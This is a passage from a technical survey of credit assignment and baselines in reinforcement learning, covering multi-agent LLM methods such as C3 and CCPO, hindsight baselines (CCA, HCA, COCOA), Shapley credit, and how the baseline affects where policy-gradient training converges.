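| Method | MATH500 accuracy, 512-token limit | MATH500 accuracy, 2,048-token limit | Training tokens, 2,048-token limit |
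|---|---|---|---|
| No training | not given | 88.5% | none |
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 88.9% | 191.9 million |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 89.0% | 213.6 million |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% | 120.0 million |

With the short limit, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.28 points on average over five training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.48 to 9.08. But the untrained team scored higher with the long limit than any trained team did with the short one. Much of the gap may therefore reflect how well each method taught the team to finish within 512 tokens.

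With the long limit, C3's lead over MAPPO was only 0.6 points on MATH500 and 1.1 points on average over four benchmarks, with one trained model per method. (MAGRPO's figure comes from before its training collapsed. Its final model scored 1.9%.)

C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO under the long limit because it generates fewer messages per problem. It generates two plans and eight solutions, or ten messages, while eight separate runs generate sixteen, so C3 needs 37.5% fewer messages. More continuations per message would improve the credits but reduce the token saving.

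### Deleting an agent instead of replacing its message

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, use a different alternative. Their method, CCPO, trains a Thinker, which writes down some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. To credit the Thinker, CCPO also has the Solver answer without it:

$$\Delta = R_{\text{team}} - R_{\text{Solver alone}}.$$

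This is a difference reward whose default action is to write nothing. It measures the value of the Thinker's presence, whereas C3 measures the value of a particular message relative to the agent's usual messages. Suppose the Thinker writes plans A and B equally often, and the team succeeds 90% of the time with A and 70% with B.

| Solver's success rate alone | Credit for A, deletion | Credit for B, deletion | Credit for A, replacement | Credit for B, replacement |
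|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 95% | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Deletion shows that the Thinker helps in the first case and hurts in the second. Replacement can't show this, because its credits average zero for any Thinker, however useful. Both methods still give the same difference in credit between A and B, as would any choice of default action. If $Q(\varnothing)$ is the expected reward without the message, deletion shifts the credit of every message at that point by $V - Q(\varnothing)$ relative to replacement. Chen and colleagues call this shift a bias and prove that extra runs do not shrink it. The deletion credit is indeed a biased estimate of a message's strict advantage, but Li and colleagues prove that the expected update is still correct, because the Solver's separate attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote.

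The shift matters when comparing credits from different points, for instance to decide which agent caused a failure. It can also change training if the algorithm normalises credits from different points together or discards small ones. Even without these steps, it can add noise, as any poorly chosen baseline can.

Chen and colleagues measured the shift by deleting the Reasoner's message on 150 problems. They looked separately at 52 problems where the choice of message strongly influenced the final answer and the sampled messages differed in estimated value. On those problems, the shift averaged 0.20 in absolute size, but its mean was 0.02 because positive and negative shifts nearly cancelled. Sampling noise inflates the absolute average, so the true shifts are probably smaller.

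CCPO then removes most of the shift itself, because it subtracts the mean credit of all runs on the same problem. What remains of the Solver's separate attempts is mainly noise. Suppose four team runs earn 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the four separate attempts earn 1, 0, 1 and 1. The Thinker's credits are then 0, 1, −1 and 0. The first, second and fourth runs all succeeded, but only the second earns any credit, because CCPO happened to pair it with a failed attempt. If the team succeeds 60% of the time and the Solver alone 50%, this pairing raises the variance of the credit from 0.24 to 0.49. (CCPO also squashes and rescales the credits, which can change how much weight each problem gets.)

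The results are mixed. With GRPO as the training algorithm, CCPO beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models, by 1 to 2.2 points. Each score comes from a single training run and has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of the 500 problems alone. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, the difference ranged from a 15-point gain to a 12.5-point loss. With another algorithm, GSPO, CCPO lowered one model's MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. Li and colleagues caution against reading much into small differences and note that CCPO used extra computation.

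The natural way to decide whether to keep a message is to compare the results with and without it. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) studies teams in which an integrator reads several proposed solutions and writes the final answer. A proposal can contain a useful equation and still reach the wrong answer through an arithmetic error. Deleting the proposal and rerunning the integrator shows whether it helped. With Gemma models, some wrong proposals did harm, but others helped again on fresh runs, so a filter that kept only correct proposals would lose useful information.

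### Imagined alternatives

Running every alternative takes computation, and some systems can't be rewound at all. A cheaper option is to have a language model judge what would have happened. AgentLocate, for example, looks for the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failure into a success. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that its judge only reasons about the recorded run and never carries out the correction. HCAPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), gives the model the outcome and uses its estimate of how likely each action was in hindsight. (Zhang's survey also places C3 in this group, but in the paper's current version the team actually runs every alternative.)

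The survey calls such estimates "model-relative", meaning that they reflect the judging model's predictions. They may be good enough to train on, but they are not evidence that the alternative would have turned out that way. Sometimes the records do not show which action was better. Suppose an unrecorded setting makes an agent choose tool 1 on half of the runs and tool 2 on the rest, and every run succeeds. Tool 1 might have worked on every run and tool 2 only on the runs where the agent used it, or the reverse. Both possibilities produce the same records, so no judge can tell them apart by reading those records.

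An imagined value can still serve as a baseline if the judge estimates it without seeing the agent's real message. If the judge reads the finished run, its estimate can depend on that message and change the expected update. Suppose plan A succeeds 60% of the time and plan B 50%. A is so clear that the problem looks easy, so after reading it the judge estimates that another plan would have succeeded 55% of the time. After reading B, it estimates 35%. A's average credit is then 0.05 and B's is 0.15, so if the policy writes both equally often, training favours B, the worse plan.

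*COSAC* (Chen et al., 2026) also avoids new runs, but does so by fitting a model in which each agent adds its own contribution to the team's reward. Such a model can miss interactions, for example when a team succeeds only if exactly one of two agents acts.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026; not the author of the survey) checked two kinds of imagined credit against real reruns in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. Within a typical run, the scores of a 72-billion-parameter judge had a rank correlation of 0.114 with the reruns. A score adapted from HCAPO had a rank correlation of 0.019, which is indistinguishable from zero.

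These comparisons used only three reruns per action, and noise in the reruns lowers the correlation. With 16 reruns, the judge's correlation rose to 0.775, but Zhang could calculate it for only 13 of 43 runs. Even with 16 reruns, two independent sets produced rankings of the steps within a run that typically had a correlation of only 0.6 with each other.

Zhang also tested whether the scores could help rescue 30 failed runs. Zhang used the HCAPO-style score to choose one of four steps to change, then used reruns to choose the best of four alternative actions at that step. This raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action. Compared with changing a step chosen at random, the gain was only 3.3 points, and the confidence interval included zero. Trying alternatives clearly helped, but it remains uncertain whether using the score led to a better choice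 of step.

*DoVer* (2025) has a language model propose explanations for a failure, then tests each one by editing a message or plan and rerunning the team from that point. A wrong explanation wastes a run, but it does not count as evidence about what caused the failure.

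## Hindsight baselines: holding luck fixed

Rerunning an alternative shows what it would have led to, but this only works in systems that can be rewound. A finished run contains information about luck, and a baseline can sometimes use it without a rerun. Mesnard and colleagues illustrate this with a soccer match in which Alice plays with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her partner Megan turns out to be a strong player and scores the winning goal.

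Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the team seemed equally likely to win or lose beforehand. The ordinary baseline is then 0, so Alice's advantage after the win is 1, and the update reinforces her mistakes. But by the end of the match, everyone can see how good Megan is. A team with such a player usually wins, so a baseline that accounts for Megan's strength is close to 1, and Alice's advantage is close to 0.

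This is a hindsight baseline because nobody knew Megan's strength when Alice acted. It is legitimate because Alice's play did not affect Megan's strength.

### The independence condition

Mesnard and colleagues call their method *counterfactual credit assignment* (CCA). Let $\Phi$ be some information from the finished run, and let $V(s,\Phi)$ be the expected return given both the situation $s$ and $\Phi$. If the action is statistically independent of $\Phi$ in any given situation, two results follow. With $\gamma = 1$, they are

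$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(G_t - V(s_t,\Phi_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G_t - V(s_t,\Phi_t))^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(G_t - V(s_t))^2\big].$$

The first result means the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. Once the situation and $\Phi$ are fixed, the baseline is a single number. By independence, learning $\Phi$ does not change the action probabilities, so the usual proof applies for every value of $\Phi$, and therefore on average.

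The second result holds because extra information cannot make the best forecast worse. $V(s,\Phi)$ is the forecast with the smallest mean squared error given $s$ and $\Phi$, and $V(s)$ is the average of these forecasts. The error of the ordinary baseline therefore splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G - V(s))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(G - V(s,\Phi))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(V(s,\Phi) - V(s))^2\big].$$

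The last term is never negative.

This guarantee covers only the advantage estimate, and the update also depends on gradient sizes. Suppose a policy with a single logit takes the first of two actions 90% of the time. On half of all days the first action earns 9 and the second −1, and on the other days they earn −9 and 1. The ordinary baseline is 0. A baseline that depends on the type of day is 8 on the first type and −8 on the second, and it reduces the mean squared advantage from 73 to 9. But it raises the variance of the update from 0.81 to 6.57, because the rare second action now has a large advantage as well as a large gradient. Such cases require an unusual pattern of rewards, and Mesnard and colleagues show that the extra variance from a noisy advantage estimate is at most a constant times the noise in that estimate.

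### What happens when the information reveals the action

In a simplified version of the soccer match, the reward is the number of goals. Alice adds one goal if she plays well, and Megan adds two if Megan plays well. Each plays well half the time, independently of the other. The table shows Alice's advantage with the ordinary baseline and with three hindsight baselines. Each hindsight baseline is the expected number of goals given some fact about the finished match.

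| Alice | Megan | Goals | Ordinary baseline | Given Megan's play | Given how many of the two played well | Given Alice's play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Well | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Well | Badly | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Badly | Well | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Badly | Badly | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Mean for good play minus mean for bad play | | | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
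| Mean squared advantage | | | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 |

Megan's play satisfies the independence condition, so the baseline can depend on it. This removes the noise from Megan's play, so good play by Alice always has an advantage of 0.5 and bad play always has an advantage of −0.5.

The last column shows a complete leak, where the baseline already includes the effect of Alice's play. Good and bad play then have the same average advantage, so Alice learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since the agent treats the outcome as a matter of chance.

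A partial leak can be worse. Suppose the baseline conditions on the number of good players, which depends on both Alice and Megan. When exactly one of them played well, the team scores more if it was Megan, so Alice learns to play badly. This baseline also has the smallest mean squared advantage in the table, so low variance is not evidence that a hindsight baseline is valid.

Mesnard and colleagues also give a correction for when the hindsight information $\Phi$ reveals something about the action. It multiplies the baseline by $\pi(a \mid s)/P(a \mid s, \Phi)$, the action's original probability divided by its probability given $\Phi$. The correction works only if $\Phi$ never rules out an action the policy might have taken. It fails in the example because a count of two rules out bad play by Alice. The ratio can also add so much variance that the hindsight baseline loses its benefit.

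### Learning to separate luck from the action

Sometimes a designer knows which facts an action cannot have affected. COMA's baseline, for example, uses the other agents' simultaneous actions. CCA is meant for cases without such knowledge, and trains three networks to find suitable information. The first computes $\Phi$ from the whole episode. The second predicts the return from the situation and $\Phi$, which pushes $\Phi$ towards facts that matter for the outcome. The third predicts the action from the same inputs. Training penalises the first network whenever these predictions differ from the policy's probabilities, which pushes information about the action out of $\Phi$.

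The main test was a task with three rooms. The first contains a key, which earns nothing by itself. The second contains ten apples, and the third has a door that gives a reward of 1 if the agent has the key. In the difficult version, all the apples in an episode are worth either 1 or 10 each, at random. An agent that collects every apple but never takes the key earns 55 on average. These are its advantages on a run where it does or does not take the key and open the door:

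| | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Key and door, ordinary baseline | 46 | −44 |
| No key, ordinary baseline | 45 | −45 |
| Key and door, baseline given the apples' value | 1 | 1 |
| No key, baseline given the apples' value | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary advantage varies by 90 with the apples' value but by only 1 with the key. CCA learned to take the key and open the door quickly and consistently. An ordinary actor-critic method, which learns a policy and a value function together, needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. When every apple was worth 1, both methods solved the task perfectly.

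Another test combined as many as six small tasks in each episode and delayed their rewards. CCA solved all of them within 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the actor-critic had learned only the tasks with large rewards.

The results also show that CCA performs worse when $\Phi$ is not fully independent of the action. In a one-step task with noisy rewards, CCA was almost unaffected by the amount of noise, but it did worse than ordinary training when there was hardly any. Mesnard and colleagues attribute this to traces of the action in $\Phi$, which made CCA treat part of the action's effect as luck. Weakening the independence penalty made performance much worse. They designed these tasks to contain a lot of luck outside the agent's control, so the gains would probably be smaller where outcomes depend mostly on the agent.

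### How likely the action looks in hindsight

An earlier method works backwards from the outcome. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, train a model to predict which action the agent took, given the situation and something that happened later. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{outcome})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{outcome} \mid s)}.$$

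If the ratio is above 1, the action makes the outcome more likely. If it is 1, the action is irrelevant to the outcome.

One version of hindsight credit assignment (HCA) uses the return as the outcome. The advantage of the action that the agent took is then

$$\Big(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a \mid s, G)}\Big)\,G.$$

Suppose Alice plays well half of the time, and her team wins 60% of matches when she does and 40% when she does not. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. After a win, the probability that she played well is 0.6, so good play gets an advantage of 1 − 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.167, while bad play gets 1 − 0.5/0.4 = −0.25. After a loss, both get 0. The ordinary baseline would give bad play an advantage of 0.5 after a lucky win, but the hindsight baseline makes that advantage negative. Averaged over wins and losses, good play gets 0.6 × 0.167 ≈ 0.1 and bad play gets 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.1, which are the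 strict advantages.

The formula works only if every return is possible after every action. In the goals example, each score reveals how Alice played, so the formula would give only half the true difference between good and bad play.

The other version uses later states. For any action $a$, whether or not the agent took it, each later reward $r_k$, received in state $s_k$, contributes

$$\Big(\frac{P(a \mid s, s_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\Big)\, r_k.$$

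Hindsight credit assignment (HCA) uses a single run to credit every action that could have led to the same states. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested it on a chain of states where each state also has a shortcut to the goal. Even when the policy rarely took the shortcut, HCA estimated the shortcut's advantage well and learned to prefer it sooner than an ordinary actor-critic did. In another task, only the first action mattered and the intermediate steps added random rewards. The version of HCA that conditions on future states was the most robust to this noise. The version that conditions on the return did no better than the ordinary method, because it had to model all the noise in the return.

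HCA needs accurate predictions of past actions, and these depend on the policy, which changes throughout training. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) found that the learned predictions lagged behind these changes. With exact predictions, the state version clearly outperformed the ordinary method on every task tested.

### Whether the reward would have come anyway

Even exact predictions can produce noisy credit when a later state reveals an action that has no effect on the reward there. In the task with the key, suppose the policy takes the key on 10% of runs and the state shows whether the agent is carrying it. In the apple room, the ratio for taking the key is 10 if the agent has it and 0 if not. The apples are worth 10 or 100 in total, so they contribute 90 or 900 to the key's credit on runs with the key, and −10 or −100 on the other runs. These contributions average to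 zero, but they are much larger than the single point from the door.

COCOA, which Meulemans, Schug and colleagues introduced in *Would I Have Gotten That Reward?* (2023), usually replaces the later state with the reward itself. Li and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, give the weight on a later event $u$ as

$$\frac{P(u \mid s, a)}{P(u \mid s)} - 1.$$

If the apples' rewards are equally likely with and without the key, their weight is zero and they add no noise. The door's reward arrives on 10% of runs overall but on every run with the key, so its weight is 1/0.1 − 1 = 9 for taking the key and −1 for leaving it. Averaged over all runs, the credit is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for taking the key and −0.1 for leaving it, which again matches the strict advantages.

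### Sharing credit among several actions

HCA, CCA and COCOA each evaluate one action at a time. Li and colleagues object that this ignores the combined influence of later actions. Their method replaces whole sets of actions and divides the resulting change in the return.

1. Record an episode with return $Y$.
2. Choose a set of steps and draw a new action at each, usually from the current policy.
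3. Replay the episode. Wherever the state and action match the original, reuse the recorded reward and next state. After a departure from the original, draw new ones.
4. Subtract the new return from $Y$ to get the set's contribution.
5. Give each action its *Shapley value*, which is the average change in the contribution when the action joins the set, over all possible orders of joining.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. The credits in an episode add up to $Y$ minus the return with every action replaced. Calculating them exactly would require a replay for every possible set of actions, so Li and colleagues estimate them from a sample of sets.

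In the skill-and-luck example, the agent's last action decides the reward on the skill branch, and a coin flip decides it on the luck branch. Suppose the policy picks every action at random, the coin is flipped as soon as the agent enters the luck branch, and a run succeeds on the skill branch.

Replacing only the last action lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.5, a loss of 0.5. Replacing only the first action gives the same branch half of the time, with nothing changed, and the luck branch otherwise, so the average reward falls to 0.75. Replacing both gives 0.5. The first action therefore accounts for a loss of 0.25 if it joins the set first and nothing if it joins second, for an average of 0.125. The last action accounts for 0.5 or 0.25, for an average of 0.375. The same calculation gives the other credits:

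| Run | Credit of first action | Credit of last action |
|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, success | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Skill branch, failure | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Luck branch, success | 0.25 | 0 |
| Luck branch, failure | −0.25 | 0 |

The last action gets no credit on the luck branch, as it should. Li and colleagues also want the first action to get more credit on a skill run than on a luck run. It does get more for a skilled success than its average across luck runs, which is zero. But it gets twice as much for a lucky success as for a skilled one, because credit on the skill branch is split between the first and last actions.

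The table also shows a problem for training. Li and colleagues state that multiplying each action's gradient by its own credit gives the same expected update as using the return, and so preserves the best policy. Their proof instead multiplies every action's gradient by the *sum* of the credits, which does give the right update. In this example, the right last action on the skill branch has a strict advantage of 0.5 but gets a credit of only 0.375, because the other 0.125 went to the first action. Here the policy would only learn the last action more slowly, but elsewhere, shortfalls that vary from step to step could change the update's direction.

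### How Shapley credit performed

Li and colleagues combined their Shapley credits with PPO and compared the result with ordinary PPO, REINFORCE and eight other credit-assignment methods, including HCA, CCA and COCOA. On a 100-step version of the skill-and-luck task without extra noise, several of these methods did as well as the Shapley method or better. When random noise with a standard deviation of 3 affected every reward, the Shapley method succeeded most often.

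The second task was a chain in which every action had to be right and each step offered a smaller reward for stopping. All methods began with a recording of one successful run. Only the Shapley method worked well on chains longer than 10 steps, and the others had collapsed by 15. Its advantage was partly due to a replay scheme that returns to runs with large credits, since the Shapley method also failed on long chains without it.

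Only the Shapley method uses a simulator that can restart from recorded states, which it needs for its replays, so the comparison favours it in that respect. When Li and colleagues count the replayed steps, the method is still about twice as efficient as the others on the skill-and-luck task, but it loses its advantage on the chain, where it used 16 replays per episode. All the tests used small problems with a limited number of states.

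### Whether these methods are counterfactual

Li and colleagues argue that "counterfactual" in the earlier work refers only to conditioning on later events. A counterfactual in Judea Pearl's sense requires a structural causal model.

The charge is fair for HCA and COCOA, whose formulas use only the probabilities of actions and outcomes. In the earlier left-or-right example, these probabilities are the same however hidden coin flips decide the rewards, so HCA always gives the choice no credit. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe their return-based credit as an action's impact when later decisions and the environment's randomness stay unchanged. This description is wrong if a single flip decides which side gives the reward, because with the same flip the other side would have had the opposite result. Elsewhere they use "counterfactual" in a weaker sense, to mean giving credit to actions the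 agent did not take.

That criticism is too strong for CCA. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the expected return given $s$, $a$ and $\Phi$ equals a counterfactual in Pearl's sense when only $s$ and $\Phi$ have been observed. This expectation averages over all runs with the same $\Phi$, so it is less specific to a particular run than a full replay would be.

Their proof also assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that two quantities are independent in the data only when the causal structure makes them so, and never because two effects happen to cancel. A coin that decides which side pays violates this. The agent's choice does affect the result, and the two are independent only because the coin is exactly fair. If $\Phi$ were that result, CCA would conclude that the other choice would have made no difference. (The expected update would still be correct, since that requires only independence.)

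### Several causal models for the same data

Every method for drawing conclusions about individual runs needs an assumption like this. Mesnard and colleagues give a medical example with three equally common genetic types, which the doctor cannot observe.

| Type | First model: with drug | First model: without drug | Second model: with drug | Second model: without drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Does not |
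| B | Recovers | Does not | Recovers | Does not |
| C | Does not | Does not | Does not | Recovers |

In both models, two thirds of patients recover with the drug and one third without it, so no trial could distinguish the models. But they differ on whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. In the first model, the patient has type A or B, and there is an even chance that they would have. In the second, they certainly would not have.

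Mesnard and colleagues argue that this does not matter for learning a good policy, because both models give the same average effect of 1/3. They would even choose the model with the least noisy estimates, whether or not its counterfactuals are true. Here they would choose the first model, whose estimated effect has a mean square of 1/6, compared with 1 for the second. Choosing this way is reasonable for training, but it cannot tell us whether the drug cured a particular patient.

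Li and colleagues also want their credits to explain individual runs, so their choice of model matters more. They assume that noise is independent for each combination of state and action, and this assumption determines the credits. When an agent picks left or right at random and wins, its choice gets a credit of 0 if a single coin toss makes both sides win or both lose, 0.25 if each side has its own toss, and 0.5 if a single toss decides which side wins. A loss gives the same credits with a minus sign, so the average credit in each model is zero. Under the independence assumption, each side has its own toss, so a winning choice gets a credit of 0.25 even though the choice doesn't affect the chance of winning.

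This conflicts with two of the paper's aims. The first is to give no credit to actions that have no effect. In the 100-step task, a coin toss determines the reward at the second step of the luck branch. Under the replay rules, changing the action at that step means tossing the coin again, so the action gets credit even though Li and colleagues say it has no effect. The second aim is to cancel luck by keeping chance events fixed. Their example is a return of 100 times a coin toss, plus 1 for the right action, where the action's effect is always 1. That is true only if both actions get the same toss, but the independence assumption requires a new toss unless the coin is part of the recorded state.

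In Alice's match, the assumption would mean that Megan's play is redrawn whenever Alice plays differently. If Alice plays badly and Megan plays well, the team scores 2 goals. The team would also average 2 goals if Alice played well and Megan's play were redrawn, so Alice's bad play gets a credit of 0 instead of −0.5. If both play badly, Alice's credit is −1. The average credit for bad play is still −0.5, but the individual credits again depend on Megan's luck. Recording Megan's play as part of the situation would remove that dependence. The match data can show that Megan plays well equally often whatever Alice does, but not that Megan would have played the same way in this match if Alice had played better.

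## How the baseline affects where learning ends

Two baselines with the same expected update can lead to different final policies. Each update is computed from sampled actions rather than an average over all possible actions, and it changes which actions the policy is likely to sample next. If an early update makes a mediocre action much more probable, the policy may never sample a better one again.

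### Low baselines commit to early choices

Chung and colleagues demonstrated this with *natural policy gradient*, a method that rescales each step to account for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. For a softmax policy, the ordinary direction after sampling action $a$ is $e_a - \pi$, where $e_a$ has a 1 for the sampled action and 0 elsewhere. The natural gradient multiplies this by the inverse of the matrix $F = \mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$. Since $F e_a/\pi(a) = e_a - \pi$, the update changes only the sampled action's logit:

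$$h_a \leftarrow h_a + \alpha\,\frac{r(a) - b}{\pi(a)}.$$

The policy samples $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, so its logit changes by $\alpha(r(a) - b)$ on average. A different baseline shifts every logit's average change by the same amount, which has no effect on a softmax policy.

The baseline does affect updates from single samples. In the three-answer example, where A, B and C earn 1, 0.7 and 0 and have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a baseline of 0.62 minimizes the variance of natural-gradient updates. For ordinary gradients, whose sizes differ, it was 0.53. Baselines of 0.12 and 1.12, each 0.5 away from 0.62, give natural-gradient updates equal variance. The table shows how much the sampled answer's logit changes with a step size of 1.

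| Sampled answer | Baseline 0.12 | Baseline 0.62 | Baseline 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.40 | 1.90 | −0.60 |
| B | 1.16 | 0.16 | −0.84 |
| C | −0.40 | −2.06 | −3.73 |

With the low baseline, sampling B makes B much more probable, so the policy is likely to sample it again and raise its probability further. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. With the high baseline, the policy makes whatever answer it has just sampled less probable, even A, and so keeps trying other answers.

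In one set of runs on this problem, the policy started from a bad point, with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88% for A, B and C. With the baseline 0.5 below the least-variance one, many of 40 runs ended on B, as did some runs with the least-variance baseline itself. With the baseline 0.5 above it, every run reached A. Using the value function as the baseline also led to A, but more slowly. The differences were smaller when the policy started with equal probabilities, although some runs with the low baseline still failed.

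### Getting stuck on the worse of two actions

The chance of getting stuck can be calculated for two actions that earn 1 and 0. Let the baseline be −1 and let $p$ be the probability of the better action. Each sample of the worse action lowers the better action's logit by $\alpha/(1-p)$ relative to the worse action's. This drop is at least $\alpha$, so $p$ shrinks exponentially when the worse action is sampled repeatedly.

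Suppose the policy starts with a 50% chance of picking each action and uses a step size of 1. Each time it picks the worse action, that action's probability rises, first to 88%, then to 96%, 98.5% and 99.4%. The chance of picking it every time is the product of the initial 50%, these probabilities and all later ones, which is about 41%. Smaller steps lower this chance, but never to zero. Chung and colleagues ran 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes and found that 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worse action, from the smallest step size to the largest.

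Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this, because sampling the better action then makes it more likely and sampling the worse action makes that one less likely, so either sample favours the better action.

Whether the baseline is too high or too low also matters. The least-variance baseline here is $1-p$. Chung and colleagues prove that if the baseline is more than 1 below this value, the policy can converge to the worse action. If it is within 1 of this value, the policy converges to the better action. If it is 1 or more above, the probability of choosing the better action eventually gets arbitrarily close to 1 but may not stay there.

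### Where the least-variance baseline fails

In the two-action problem, learning with the least-variance baseline always ends at the best action, but Chung and colleagues prove that it can fail with three actions. When the rewards are 1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for the third action, and all three start with equal probability, natural policy gradient with this baseline has a positive chance of settling on B. Another baseline, with higher variance, reaches A with probability 1.

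The least-variance baseline starts at about 0.57, so B's advantage starts at about 0.13 and sampling B makes B more likely. If the policy keeps sampling B, the baseline falls towards 0.5, because it gives increasing weight to the two rare answers, whose rewards average 0.5. B's advantage then grows towards 0.2, and the policy can commit to B just as it committed to the worse action in the two-action problem.

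Any fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1, which the paper calls a *gap baseline*, succeeds because only A can then have a positive advantage. Sampling A raises its probability, and sampling B or C lowers the probability of the sampled answer, so A's probability never falls. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the best two answers earn, which is usually unknown during training. The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning that lower variance does not guarantee a better final policy than as a method for choosing a baseline.

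### Why the value function reaches the best action

The value function starts at the same 0.57 but moves the other way. As B becomes more probable, the policy's mean reward rises towards B's reward of 0.7, so B's advantage shrinks towards zero. Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, prove that with this baseline, natural policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1.

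The argument depends on how fast the policy's probability of choosing other actions falls. Suppose the policy samples B at every step and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

1. B's advantage is at most $1 - \pi(B)$, the probability left for the other answers. Each step therefore shrinks along with that probability.
2. As a result, $1 - \pi(B)$ falls no faster than in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.
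3. The sum of $1/t$ over all steps is infinite, so the chance of never sampling another answer is zero.
4. Once A has become probable enough, the mean reward exceeds 0.7. B's advantage turns negative and B starts losing probability.

Without a baseline, each sample of B raises its logit by at least $0.7\alpha$. If the policy keeps sampling B, the probability of choosing any other action falls exponentially. The sum of that probability over all steps is finite, so the policy may sample B forever.

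Mei and colleagues conclude that using the value function as the baseline helps natural-gradient training mainly by making the updates less aggressive. Variance cannot explain the difference in where learning ends, because they show that it grows without bound as the policy approaches a single action, with or without this baseline. This happens because the updates divide by the probability of the sampled action.

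Even when a policy is guaranteed to learn the best action eventually, it can take a very long time. In one simulation with 20 actions, the best action earned about 0.97 on average and the second best 0.95, and the rewards were very noisy. The policy started with an 88% chance of choosing the second-best action and took about 8 million updates to switch to the best one.

### How far these results extend

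The proofs cover small problems in which every action in every situation has its own logit. Mei and colleagues also assume that the algorithm knows the true value function. Neither assumption holds for a language model, whose answers share parameters and whose baseline is an estimate.

Most of the results also concern the natural gradient, and ordinary policy gradient is less prone to permanent failure. In the two-action problem with a baseline of −1, sampling the worse action changes the relative logit by only $\alpha p$, instead of $\alpha/(1-p)$. The step shrinks as the better action becomes rare, so $p$ falls roughly as $1/(\alpha t)$. This is the same borderline rate as with the value function baseline, and it is slow enough that the policy eventually samples the better action again. Chung and colleagues prove that ordinary policy gradient converges to the better action in this problem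 with any fixed baseline, if the step sizes decrease at a suitable rate. But they also found that, in practice, runs with a negative baseline could stay near the worse action for a long time.

Another experiment used a maze of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room. With natural gradients, lower baselines made the policy nearly deterministic sooner and often left it on a poor route. When the baseline was set 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the agent ended up unable to reach any goal in time. Agents trained with higher baselines earned more reward, but their policies did not fully converge.

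With ordinary gradients, raising or lowering the baseline by a fixed amount made little difference in the maze. When Chung and colleagues scaled the change to the size of the advantages, the higher baseline kept the agent exploring but reduced its reward. So a higher baseline is not always better, even when variance is equal.

Training can avoid getting stuck if a different policy chooses the actions. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient then converges to the best action with any bounded baseline, as long as the sampling policy keeps trying every action often enough. Its smallest action probability may shrink over time, but it must shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. The proof requires *importance weights*, which multiply each update by the ratio of the action's probability under the policy in training to its probability under the sampling policy.

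### Data from an older policy

Language models are often trained on samples from another policy because generating and scoring answers takes time. Many systems keep training while an older copy of the model generates the next batch of answers, or reuse the same answers for several updates. The baseline then affects even the expected update.

Let $\mu$ be the older policy and $\pi_\theta$ the one in training. Without importance weights, the baseline contributes

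$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

If the older policy $\mu$ and the current policy $\pi_\theta$ are the same, the baseline term is zero by the usual proof. Otherwise, it is the baseline $b$ times the gradient for imitating $\mu$'s answers, whether good or bad. The algorithm subtracts this term, so lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta$ times the imitation gradient, and raising the baseline pushes the model away from $\mu$.

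Importance weights would restore the cancellation, since weighting each answer by $\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)$ turns an average over the older policy's answers into an average over the current policy's. But an answer's weight is the product of its per-token probability ratios. If these ratios are independent with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, the product over 1,000 tokens has a variance of about 21,000.

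Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens without the weights. For a softmax policy with one logit per answer, the expected change in the logit of answer $y$ is proportional to

$$\mu(y)\,(r(y) - b) - (\bar r_\mu - b)\,\pi(y),$$

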